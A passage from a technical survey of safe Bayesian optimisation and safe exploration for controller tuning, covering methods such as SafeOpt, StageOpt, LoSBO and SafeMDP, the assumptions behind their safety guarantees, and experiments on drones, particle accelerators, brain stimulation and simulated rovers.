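An ordinary Bayesian search would have started at k₁ = k₂ = 0.1, where the uncertainty was greatest, and those gains would have made the drone unstable. The comparison is a little unfair to the ordinary method because, as Berkenkamp and colleagues say, an engineer would in practice exclude gains already known to be unsafe.

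The experiment shows that a safe search can tune a real machine in very few trials. It is weaker evidence of how often such a search fails, because even if each trial had a 5 percent chance of breaking the limit, about one search in five would get through 30 trials without a violation. The safety limit was set on the performance score. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that an unstable drone scores badly over a long enough trial, so the score is a reasonable substitute for stability, but a controller could score well overall and still come too close to a wall for a moment. A follow-up, *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, addresses this by adding separate limits, for example on the machine's state or its commands.

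### Exploring first and optimising second

SafeOpt chooses its next trial by comparing the widths of confidence intervals. With separate limits, one interval may be in degrees and another in newtons, so changing the units could change which setting the algorithm tests next.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) describes StageOpt, which avoids the comparison between safety and performance by splitting the search into two stages. The first stage only enlarges the safe set. At each step, it tests the possible expander with the most uncertain safety value. A setting must pass every safety limit to count as safe. This stage ends when the remaining uncertainty is small enough or the safe set has stopped growing. The second stage looks for the best performance inside the safe set and can use almost any standard search method. A common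 one tests the setting with the highest upper bound on performance.

The guarantee holds with high probability and covers both stages. The first stage tests only safe settings and certifies the reachable region to within ε. The second finds a setting whose performance is within a chosen tolerance of the best in that region.

In simulations with 30 random problems and ten starting points for each, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found the best settings sooner, but the two were about equal with a single safety limit and ordinary measurements. The researchers made the safety values vary ten times less than the performance values, a mismatch that StageOpt is designed to handle. They also tried a constrained search that limited the risk of each trial to one in 1,000. This limit restricted the search so much that it failed to find the best setting.

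StageOpt's weakness is that its first stage does not take performance into account. If trials are scarce, it may use them to certify settings that nobody would want.

The same paper reports an experiment with a patient with paralysis in all four limbs, who had a 32-channel electrode implanted to stimulate the spinal cord. The goal was to improve grip without causing pain or other harm. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, StageOpt chose the electrode patterns, while the team searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths for each. To assess performance, the algorithm used comparisons between patterns instead of absolute scores.

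None of the patterns was unsafe. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that the search had found the whole safe region, and after about 400 its patterns clearly outperformed the best one the physicians had chosen. This is impressive for such a delicate task, but there was only one patient. The model also assumes, as Sui and colleagues point out, that the patient's response to stimulation doesn't change. If ten weeks of practice improved the patient's grip, some of the gain may not be due to the patterns.

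### Controllers with many settings

SafeOpt checks every combination of settings on a grid. With 100 values for each setting, two settings give 10,000 combinations, four give 100 million and 16 give 10³². Checking for expanders is especially slow because SafeOpt may have to update the model separately for each safe combination.

One remedy is to drop the grid. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (Zagorowska, König and colleagues, 2023) rewrites SafeOpt's choice of the next trial as a series of optimisation problems that standard numerical software can solve. On an industrial machine that positions parts with an error of less than a micrometre, the method needed a seventh of the computation of an exhaustive search. It also tracked 30 percent better than an existing safe learning method, because the best setting no longer had to lie on a grid point.

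Another is to search along one line at a time. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, alternate between two phases:

1. Test a few safe settings in a small ball around the best one so far, and use the model to predict the best setting in the ball.
2. Draw a line from the old best setting through the new one, and search along it.

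The software then repeats both phases from the best point it has found. Each search takes little computation because it follows a line, which has only one dimension however many settings there are. Every trial still has to be in the safe set, but the method may stop at a good point nearby and miss a better one in another direction.

The researchers used this method on two accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. SwissFEL fires electrons through rows of magnets to produce very short X-ray pulses. About 100 settings can strongly affect its beam, and stray electrons can gradually demagnetise the magnets. The other accelerator, HIPA, produces a 1.3-megawatt proton beam. A safety system shuts off the beam if the losses at any monitor exceed their limit.

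The team tuned up to 16 settings while respecting 224 limits, and reported promising results on both machines. They adapted the method to the accelerators in three ways. First, no trial could move further than a tenth of the allowed range from the current best setting, because the feedback systems that steady the beam can't follow sudden changes. Second, they added a safety margin, because the model predicts the average loss, and a setting whose average is just under the limit will exceed it in some individual readings. Third, operators could watch a live plot of the predicted safe region along the current line and correct the model if it looked wrong.

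At HIPA, the search is designed to avoid unsafe settings, and an independent safety system shuts off the beam if the search selects one anyway. Engineers often study these two safeguards separately. With both in place, a mistake usually causes a delay, because the accelerator is slow to restart, but is much less likely to wreck the machine.

### Brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation treats tremor and other symptoms with small electric currents from an implanted electrode. Cole, Connolly and colleagues (2024) write in *SAFE-OPT* that a trained clinician has to find each patient's settings by trial and error, which can take months. A safe search suits this task because trials are slow, patients differ and some settings do harm. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* warns that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure.

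*Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* describes a system that measures tremor with a smartwatch and automatically adjusts the stimulation settings for patients with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. Cooper and Netoff's work is at an earlier stage. In *Multidimensional Bayesian Estimation for Deep Brain Stimulation Using the SafeOpt Algorithm* (2022), they developed their method using a simulated patient response. They hope to help with symptoms such as difficulty walking, which often respond poorly to stimulation, perhaps because clinicians usually choose the settings to treat other symptoms.

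The *Failure modes* paper found in simulations that standard Bayesian optimisation did poorly when the treatment had a small effect, as most treatments in neurology and psychiatry do. Uncertainty was greatest at the edges of the allowed range, so the search kept testing there. This wastes trials and, if the edges include the strongest currents, exposes patients to the settings most likely to harm them. Methods that corrected this behaviour did substantially better.

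### How widely engineers use it

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers, published up to 2025, that used Bayesian optimisation to tune a controller directly on hardware. Only 16 of them, about one in seven, used safe exploration, and more than half (57) used the method without extensions. Ten used constrained searches and five used crash-tolerant ones (a few papers appear in more than one group). The review covers the leading journals and conferences in control and robotics but only some papers from elsewhere, so it doesn't measure use in medicine or unpublished use in industry.

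Six of the 16 safe searches ran on laboratory demonstrators such as quadrotors and pendulums. Five ran on industrial or process-control equipment, including a free-electron laser and electric motors, and two ran on walking robots. The other three tuned a soft gripper, a racing car and a hockey-playing robot. Safe exploration has therefore spread beyond laboratory demonstrators, but only a minority of papers use it, even where a bad trial can break something. Most of the 110 papers tuned fewer than ten settings.

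In most practical applications of safe exploration, researchers set the multiplier to 2 or 3 rather than calculating it from a theorem. Stenger and colleagues say this often invalidates the formal guarantee, though the search may still behave cautiously.

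## Whether the assumptions behind safe Bayesian optimisation hold

Calculating the multiplier from the theorem doesn't secure the proof of safety by itself, because the proof also relies on facts about a function that nobody knows yet. Written out as an argument, the guarantee has seven premises:

1. The safety measure belongs to the class of functions that the chosen kernel can describe.
2. Its RKHS norm, a measure of its complexity, is at most a known number B.
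3. It changes no faster than a known Lipschitz constant L allows.
4. The measurement noise behaves as assumed.
5. The starting settings are safe.
6. The machine doesn't change during the search.
7. The software calculates the width of its confidence bounds from these quantities.

Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial breaks the safety limit.

The mathematics is sound, but an engineer may not be able to know before the first trial whether its assumptions are true. Nor can the engineer tune B or L by trial and error on a real machine, because the failed attempts would be the accidents that the method is meant to prevent.

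### What the RKHS norm measures

RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the class of functions that can be built by adding up copies of the kernel. With the bell-shaped kernel from the previous section, each copy is a bump centred on some setting:

f(x) = a₁ k(x, x₁) + a₂ k(x, x₂) + …

The squared norm combines the sizes of the bumps with how much they overlap:

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

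If k(x, x) = 1, a single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1, and two such bumps far apart have a norm of √2, or about 1.4. The norm is never smaller than the function's greatest height, but rapid change raises it much more than height does. A function that equals 1 at one setting and −1 at another has a norm of at least √(2 / (1 − k)), where k is the kernel value between the two settings.

| Distance between the settings | Smallest possible norm |
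|---|---|
| 2 length-scales | 1.5 |
| 0.5 length-scales | 4.1 |
| 0.1 length-scales | 20 |

Safety depends on an upper bound on the function's norm, but measurements can establish only a lower bound, because the function may dip sharply between two tested settings.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper limit on it. For some kernels, for example, the norm is a kind of energy that penalises fast oscillation, which helps intuition but doesn't give a number. An engineer may know that braking a metre later leaves a metre less road and still not know whether the norm is 3 or 30. Many other kernel methods avoid this difficulty because they only need the norm to be finite.

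### How the norm sets the width of the bounds

Most later papers write β for the multiplier that the original SafeOpt paper called √β_t. Fiedler and colleagues recommend a formula for it that software can calculate from the data:

β = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ )

R is a limit on the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance used in the Gaussian process, and K is the matrix of kernel values between the tested settings. The second term covers the noise, and the first is the norm bound B, so each unit added to B widens the bounds by one standard deviation on each side.

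The previous section's example used a length-scale of 1, a noise level of 0.1 and a safety threshold of 0, and its single trial at x = 0 gave a result of 1. With δ = 0.01, the noise term is 3.7.

| How β is chosen | β | Lower bound at x = 0 | Furthest setting certified as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Calculated with B = 1 | 4.7 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Calculated with B = 5 | 8.7 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
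| Calculated with B = 10 | 13.7 | −0.37 | None |

With B = 10, a result ten noise standard deviations above the threshold doesn't certify even the setting that produced it.

### What happens with a fixed multiplier

Fiedler and colleagues found published searches that fixed β at 2, 3 or 4. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used a shortcut like this, usually because the theoretical bounds were too wide to allow any exploration. A fixed value violates the seventh premise, so the theorem no longer applies even if the other six hold.

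To test whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 random functions, each with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and calculated the bounds with β = 2. On average, the function went outside its bounds at one or more points in 27 percent of the data sets, but this rate varied widely between functions.

A function can leave its bounds without causing an accident, for instance when its value is better than predicted. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran the search itself, with 20 trials per run and 10,000 runs for each of 100 functions. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average, so that only some settings were safe.

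| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (true norm) | B = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0 | 0 |
| Runs with a violation, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that never got started | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% |

(Performance is how far the chosen setting lies between the safety threshold, at 0 percent, and the best possible value, at 100 percent.)

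With β = 2, 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function broke the safety limit, compared with about one run in 25 across all the functions. The worst case is the right comparison because the theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most δ for every function that satisfies its premises, and an engineer with only one machine can't rely on an average over functions. With the assumed norm bound B set to 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the average failure rate was just under the guaranteed limit of 1 percent, but the rate on one function was 13 times that limit.

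These functions were artificial, and a norm of 10 is large enough to make β = 2 a poor choice. Functions on real machines may have smaller norms, and the quadrotor search that used β = 2 completed its 30 trials without a violation. So the experiment shows that a fixed multiplier can fail badly, but not how often this happens on hardware.

Fiedler and colleagues call the version with a calculated β Real-β-SafeOpt. It had no violations in a million runs when given the true norm. But someone still has to supply that norm, and the B = 2.5 column shows what can happen when the supplied value is too low.

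### Why a very cautious bound is no cure

Choosing a B so large that it must be above the true norm protects the machine, but often by preventing the search from starting. In the experiment, 30 percent of runs never started even when B was set to the exact norm, and 68 percent never started when B was twice the norm.

There is also no way to tell what counts as a cautious value. Doubling the expected load on a bridge is cautious because engineers have a reasonable idea of the load, but here the initial guess may be ten times too small, and doubling it would still leave it too low.

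### Whether the function fits the kernel

The first premise looks harmless, because many common kernels are universal: on a bounded range, functions from their class can come as close as one likes to any continuous function. But the approximating function may have an enormous norm. In the running example, a car that starts to brake at a gap of b metres stops b − 50 metres from the obstacle, which is a straight line. On a continuous range, the class of the bell-shaped kernel contains no straight line except zero, so this very simple safety measure has an infinite norm. Functions in the class can get closer and closer to the line, but only with larger and larger norms. (An engineer who suspected a straight line could subtract it first and let the Gaussian process model only the departures from it.)

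In practice, a wrong length-scale is probably the greater danger. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length-scale four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt broke the safety limit in roughly a tenth of runs, even though it was given the true function's norm. (Their paper gives 12.57 percent as the average and 9.43 percent for the worst function, which can't both be right.) A length-scale five times too short hurt performance more. Using the wrong kernel family with the right length-scale made almost no difference.

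Engineers commonly re-estimate the kernel's length-scale as data come in. This may improve the predictions, but the standard theorem assumes a fixed kernel, and theory for the adaptive case is developing slowly.

### Replacing the norm with a Lipschitz constant

Fiedler and colleagues' main proposal is to remove the Gaussian process from the safety decision altogether. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of any measurement error. After a trial at x gives the result y, it adds every setting x′ for which

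y − E − L d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the settings and h is the safety threshold. The proof takes one line. The true value at x is at least y − E, and the function can't fall by more than L × d on the way to x′, so f(x′) is at least h. If the two limits are correct and the starting settings are safe, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

The Gaussian process still determines which safe setting to try next. A bad kernel or a bad β can waste trials but can't make one unsafe, so engineers can adjust both during the search. In the same experiment, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.018 percent of runs and reached a performance of 90.9 percent, better than every version of SafeOpt. There is no proof that it will find the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, though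 they haven't seen this happen.

In the experiment, the researchers set the algorithms' Lipschitz constant by measuring the steepest slope of the true function, which an engineer wouldn't know, and adding 10 percent. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving the constant from physics or a detailed simulation. Estimating it by experiment on the machine is circular, since those experiments would already have to be safe.

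A Lipschitz constant L derived from physics can also be too small if the engineer looks at only part of the range. Suppose the car always starts braking 60 metres from the obstacle, and the setting being tuned is its braking strength a. From 20 m/s it stops 60 − 200/a metres short of the obstacle. At a = 5 m/s² this margin is 20 metres, and it shrinks at a rate of 8 metres per m/s² as braking is reduced slightly. After a first trial at 5 m/s², an engineer who takes L = 8 would certify everything down to 5 − 20/8 = 2.5 m/s². But the margin shrinks faster as braking gets weaker, and the true limit is about 3.3 m/s². At 2.5 m/s² the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. Covering the whole range from 2.5 to 5 m/s² requires L = 32, which after the same trial certifies settings only down to about 4.4 m/s².

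Still, a colleague could find this mistake by checking the formula for the stopping distance. Nobody could check a guess that the norm is 10 in the same way, which seems to me the best argument for LoSBO.

### Noise, starting settings and a changing machine

LoSBO's noise limit has to hold for every measurement. In the earlier car example, where the setting is the gap b, L = 1 and E = 1 metre, a trial at b = 60 leaves 10 metres. If one faulty reading gave 13 metres, LoSBO would certify settings down to b = 48, where the car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. The safe set never shrinks, so later readings can't undo the error.

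SafeOpt's later proofs allow unbounded noise as long as large errors are very rare, as with a bell curve. They also assume the same noise limit at every setting. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, point out that radar, lidar and network delays can produce large errors more often than these proofs allow, and that noise on real machines often depends on the setting. Their software simulates the noise many times and uses the largest simulated error as its limit. To be 99.9 percent confident, throughout the search, that at most one error in 1,000 will exceed the limit, an engineer measuring one quantity needs about 7,400 simulated errors at the first trial and somewhat more later. The method still needs the RKHS norm, as well as a realistic simulation of the noise.

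The assumption that the starting settings are safe is usually the easiest to defend, because engineers can choose ones that have worked for years. But the settings have to be safe under the conditions of the search. If the car's record at b = 60 comes from dry roads and the test track is so slippery that the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the first trial ends in a collision at 6 m/s.

Conditions can also change during the search. Suppose the search has correctly certified b = 55, and then the brakes heat up and deliver 3.5 m/s² instead of 4. The car now needs 57 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s. SafeOpt's bounds can only tighten, so it cannot withdraw a certificate. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) addresses changing functions with a kernel that covers time as well as settings, so old results count as weaker evidence than new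 ones. However, it assumes a known norm bound that holds at every step of the search, and that bound must also cover how the function changes over time.

### Estimating the norm from data

Some recent work still takes the norm as given. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known bound B on the error of its starting model and argues that nobody can certify any controller as safe without some assumption about the unknown system.

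Other researchers try to estimate the norm during the search. The norm of the fitted curve is easy to calculate, but Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) note in *PACSBO* that it approaches the true norm from below as data accumulate. Using it directly would make the search too risky, especially at the start.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, instead generate 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, calculate the norm of each and choose one of the largest values, about the 78th largest with their settings. A neural network makes a separate estimate, which can raise the result but is not used in the proof. As the data accumulate, the random functions differ less and the estimate tightens.

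The proof assumes that the norm of the true function is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness, because the true function is fixed by nature and nobody can sample from nature's distribution. Their assumption replaces a guess about one number with a guess about which kinds of function are typical. The guarantee is also weaker. With their settings and 99 percent confidence in the estimate, the whole search is safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 percent.

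In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm twice, well within the promised rate. But the researchers built the test functions in much the same way as the random ones, so the assumption was close to true by design.

The comparisons with SafeOpt are more informative. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt failed to find the best setting in time when it assumed a norm of 25, and made unsafe trials when it assumed 1. The new method stayed safe and found the best setting. The researchers then tested controllers trained by reinforcement learning for six simulated tasks under changed conditions, such as added wind for a lunar lander. They used each method to learn a constant correction to the controller's actions. The new method improved all six controllers without breaking the safety limit. SafeOpt often broke the limit when it assumed a small norm, and mostly explored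 very little or stopped early when it assumed a large one.

Part of the advantage comes from estimating separate norms for small regions around the tested settings. A function is often roughest where the machine becomes unstable, and there is no reason to search there. Suppose a system's distance from equilibrium is multiplied by a factor a at every step. After 100,000 steps, the distance has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 if a = 0.9999, and grown by about the same factor if a = 1.0001. A single norm for the whole range would have to allow for that jump everywhere.

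*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) also estimates the norm from samples and checks the resulting error bound on a curve fitted to 50 data points.

### Sampling whole functions

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, drop both the norm and the Lipschitz constant. The engineer specifies a recipe for generating random functions that might resemble the unknown one. At each round, the software does the following:

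1. It draws a random function from the recipe and a random set of measurement errors.
2. It adjusts the function so that it fits the data once those errors are removed.
3. It repeats this until it has enough functions.
4. At each setting, it takes the lowest and highest values among them as the confidence bounds.

A standard theorem gives the number of functions needed, which was 21,338 in an example with 1,000 candidate settings. Only 41 of them ever supplied a lowest or highest value, so the rest had no effect on the bounds. A refined theorem that takes this into account required only 674 functions, which also gave tighter bounds over most of the range. The method can include functions with sudden jumps, which a Lipschitz constant rules out.

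The guarantee again depends on the true function being typical of those the recipe produces, and Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong recipe to future work. The guarantee also applies to each trial separately. At their settings, each trial has at least a 90 percent probability of avoiding a violation. If that probability were exactly 90 percent and the trials were independent, a search of 20 trials would have only a 12 percent chance of no violations.

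The method did much better on hardware. It tuned two settings of a controller that balances a pendulum on a rotating arm, with limits of 90 degrees for the arm and 45 degrees for the pendulum. It broke neither limit in 20 trials, and the pendulum ended up swinging much less. The 2024 and 2025 methods were tested on the same type of pendulum, and the 2025 method completed 30 safe trials. These results are encouraging, but they come from one research group and one small machine.

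### Limiting the rate of violations

Conformal prediction methods adjust uncertainty estimates according to how often earlier ones were wrong. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, use them to control the share of trials that break the limit. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, allows some violations in exchange for assuming nothing about the shape of the safety measure.

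The algorithm keeps a running score, Δ, and updates it after each trial:

Δ_new = Δ_old + η (error − target)

The error is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, and η determines how strongly the algorithm reacts. A higher score gives a larger β. When the score reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the algorithm goes back to the starting settings, which are known to be safe.

Suppose the engineers allow 30 percent of 50 trials to be unsafe, set η = 2 and start with a score of 0. The formula in the paper gives an internal target of 0.276. An unsafe first trial raises the score to 1.45, so the next trial must use a starting setting. That safe trial lowers the score to 0.90, which gives β = 1.6. Another safe trial lowers the score to 0.35 and β to 0.45. After one more, β is zero, and the algorithm uses its predictions with no margin. It therefore takes more risk after each safe trial until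 one is unsafe, but the forced returns to starting settings ensure that no more than 15 of the 50 trials are unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial functions with a length-scale three times too long. SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe trials below 30 percent throughout. SafeOpt's share exceeded 30 percent for a considerable part of the search, although SafeOpt aims for no violations and the researchers had given it the norm calculated with the correct kernel. SAFE-BOCP also found slightly better settings, reaching 97.5 percent of the best possible value compared with 94.5 percent for SafeOpt.

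With noisy measurements, the algorithm counts a trial as unsafe unless the result clears the safety limit by a margin. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability. Engineers need either a bound on how often large measurement errors occur or a sample of real errors from which to estimate that bound. The starting settings must also stay safe for the whole search, because the algorithm relies on them whenever it has to retreat.

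Whether controlling the rate of violations is enough depends on how much harm each one does. Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to film recommendations, where a trial is unsafe if the user rates the film below 4 out of 5, and a few such trials do little harm. For the car, 15 unsafe trials would mean 15 collisions with the obstacle.

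## Learning which states are safe

A search over settings can try any certified setting next because each trial starts afresh, but a machine that is learning about states has to travel through them. A rover, for example, can measure a hillside only by driving onto it, and then has to continue from there. So a state is fit to visit only if it is safe, the machine can reach it without passing through an unsafe state, and the machine can get back afterwards, a property called returnability.

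### A safe cell with no way out

Suppose a rover starts in cell A of a six-cell map. The cells are one metre apart, and the rover can move up, down, left or right. It can roll down any slope on this map, but it may break if it climbs more than 0.47 metres in one move, a slope of 25 degrees.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | A: 0 m | B: 0.2 m | C: 0.4 m |
| Bottom row | D: 1.0 m | E: −0.4 m | F: 1.2 m |

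The rover can drive from A to B and C and back again. Standing on D would be harmless, but the climb from A is too steep. The rover can drop from B into E and stand there without damage, but it cannot get out because every exit climbs at least 0.6 metres. A search that checked only whether E was safe and reachable would strand the rover there.

If F were at 0 metres instead of 1.2, the rover could leave E by climbing 0.4 metres to F and another 0.4 metres to C. To find such routes, the software starts from a set S̄ of cells it already trusts and a larger set S of cells it has classified as safe, and computes

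return(S, S̄) = S̄ together with { s in S : some safe move leads from s into S̄ }

With S̄ = {A, B, C}, the first application adds F and the second adds E. Repeating the operation until it adds no new cells gives every cell with a safe way back of any length.

But the rover doesn't have the height table. Even if F is actually low, E has to stay off limits until the rover has learned enough about F to trust the climb. So the rover should look at F first, from C.

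### Exploring an unknown map

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes an early method that required a rover to be able to return with a chosen probability. On Mars terrain, the rover covered more ground with this method at a 98 percent safety level than with ordinary exploration, which soon left it stuck in a crater. The method also took more than three times as long to plan each step.

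Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined returnability with SafeOpt. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, models the unknown safety measure with a Gaussian process and repeats five steps:

1. Use SafeOpt's test to classify states near the trusted ones as safe.
2. Keep only the states that the machine can reach in one move from the trusted set and from which a safe route leads back to it.
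3. Find the expanders among the trusted states, as in SafeOpt.
4. Travel to the most uncertain expander by the shortest safe route.
5. Take a measurement and update the model.

The guarantee has the same form as SafeOpt's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the machine never enters an unsafe state, and after a finite number of measurements it has explored everything it could safely reach and return from, up to an error ε. The proof needs a known bound on the RKHS norm, a known Lipschitz constant and bounded noise, so the doubts about those numbers apply here too. It also assumes the machine moves exactly as commanded, and that the starting states are safe and connected to each other by safe routes.

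The researchers tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with one cell per square metre. The simulated rover could climb 30 degrees, and they set the safety limit for slopes at 25. It started on fairly level ground, with a hill it couldn't climb on one side and a crater it couldn't leave on the other. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe move.

| Method | What happened |
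|---|---|
| Checks safety but not the way back | Soon reached a state with no safe route to its next target |
| Checks the way back but not safety | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Moves at random | Attempted an unsafe move |
| Checks both, but ignores expanders | Stayed safe and explored only a small part |
| SafeMDP | Stayed safe and explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area |

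The first two rows are good evidence that neither check is enough alone. The run is weaker evidence for the guarantee, because Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which aims at safety in each iteration but not over the whole run. They also had to tune the model to get both safety and useful exploration, which couldn't be done for a rover arriving on unknown ground.

SafeMDP is also designed to explore rather than to collect reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) reports that, in a later Mars simulation, SafeMDP collected only 34 percent of the reward available to a rover given the map in advance. The newer algorithm, SNO-MDP, therefore explores first and then heads for the most valuable safe places.

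Terrain mostly stays the same, but other hazards change over time. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, point out that a safe region can shrink around the machine until it has no viable action left. For example, the rover's route back may close after it sets out. Their algorithm therefore tries to keep as many safe states as possible available in the worst case.

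### Replacing the Gaussian process

The time a Gaussian process needs for an update grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as long. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace it with a weighted average of the measurements taken within a distance λ. A new measurement changes the averages only in nearby cells, so an update takes the same time however much data there is. The error of the average is, with high probability, at most

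Lλ + a noise term that shrinks as measurements accumulate

where L is the Lipschitz constant. Like LoSBO's, the guarantee needs L but not the RKHS norm.

With the settings of the Mars test (L = 0.08, λ = 1 cell and a noise level of 0.04), ten measurements near a cell give a bound of about 0.15, and 100 give 0.10. More data cannot bring it below 0.08. The method therefore needs more measurements than a Gaussian process to certify the same ground.

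On a Mars map of 40 by 40 cells, Murali and colleagues' method finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP. It made no unsafe moves, while SNO-MDP made one. They also report that it certified nearly three times as many safe states, but their figure of 1,979 exceeds the map's 1,600 cells, so that comparison is best ignored until someone explains the discrepancy. They carried over the value of L from artificial maps. Using it on Mars means assuming that the ground takes at least about seven cells to steepen from flat to the 29-degree limit, which somebody would have to know beforehand about terrain such as a crater rim.

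### Regions of attraction and Lyapunov functions

A rover can stop in any of the finite number of cells on its map, but a pendulum balanced upright has a continuous range of angles and speeds and can't pause at 20 degrees while the software computes. For such a machine, a natural safe set is the region of attraction, which is the set of states from which a given controller brings the machine back to its target and keeps it within the region on the way.

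Simulating every starting state would be endless. A Lyapunov function avoids this. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step as the controlled machine moves. The energy of a mechanical system often works. Suppose V falls everywhere in the level set { x : V(x) ≤ c } except at the target itself. To leave the set, the machine would have to raise V above c, which it can't do, so it stays inside and V keeps falling until the machine reaches the target. (With a persistent disturbance, as Schoellig and colleagues explain, the argument shows only that the state settles near the target, at a distance that depends on the disturbance.)

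Take a system with one state variable that moves according to

x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + 0.5 x(k)³

and let V = x². From 0.8 the next state is 0.66, so V falls. From 1.2 it is 1.46, so V rises and the system runs away. The true region of attraction is every state between −1 and 1. An engineer whose model contained only the first term, 0.5x, would conclude that every state was safe.

Experiments can correct the model without leaving the region. Suppose the engineer knows that states up to 0.5 are safe, can measure the model's error to within 0.02, and knows that the error changes by at most 1.5 per unit of x. A measurement at 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.08. From a state x a little further out, the next state is then at most

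0.5x + 0.08 + 1.5(x − 0.5)

which is smaller than x as long as x is below 0.67. The safe region has grown, and the next measurement can take place at its new edge.

| State measured | Largest possible model error there | New edge of the region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

The growth stops at about 0.98, because closer to 1 the measurement error of 0.02 is larger than the amount by which x shrinks.

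*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) turns this into an algorithm. A Gaussian process models the error and gives an upper bound on dV/dt, the rate at which V changes. The software checks this bound on a grid of states with spacing τ. The bound must be below −Lτ, rather than zero, because dV/dt could rise by Lτ between grid points. The software then finds the largest level set that passes, sends the machine to the most uncertain state inside it, takes a measurement there and repeats the process.

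With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated region always lies within the true one. This guarantee requires a norm bound on the model error, a smooth and bounded starting model, a target at which the real machine stays at rest, and bounded measurement noise. A Lyapunov function V must also be supplied, and it must already work in a small starting region. A poor choice of V can leave much of the true region undiscovered, but it doesn't endanger the machine.

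The algorithm was tested on a simulated pendulum that could not recover once it tilted more than 30 degrees. The starting model underestimated the pendulum's mass by a third and ignored friction. The safe region computed from that model included states from which the pendulum would have fallen. After 100 measurements, the learned region lay inside the true safe region.

### Improving the controller at the same time

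The 2016 method keeps the controller fixed. Changing the controller changes its region of attraction, so an update that improves performance could make the machine's current state unsafe.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that improves the controller while expanding the safe region. In each round, the software adjusts the controller, computes the largest level set in which the Lyapunov function V is sure to fall under the new controller, and finds the state-action pairs that are sure to keep the next state in that set. It tries the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, then uses the current controller to bring the machine back. If an update shrinks the region, the software can return to the previous controller.

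In theory, this method explores as much as one given the dynamics to within ε. But finding the best controller in each round is intractable, so Berkenkamp and colleagues ran a version that makes an approximate update and loses the exploration guarantee. They say this version keeps the safety guarantee, but they fixed the confidence multiplier at 2, which they say covers each state separately, not all of them together.

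Their controller was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. After 50 measurements on a simulated pendulum, the certified region had grown much larger and lay inside the true region. Control had also improved greatly, and the pendulum had never fallen. This is an advance on tuning two gains, since the network has over a thousand weights, but a pendulum is about the simplest machine on which the method could be tried.

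### Safe sets that respond to new data

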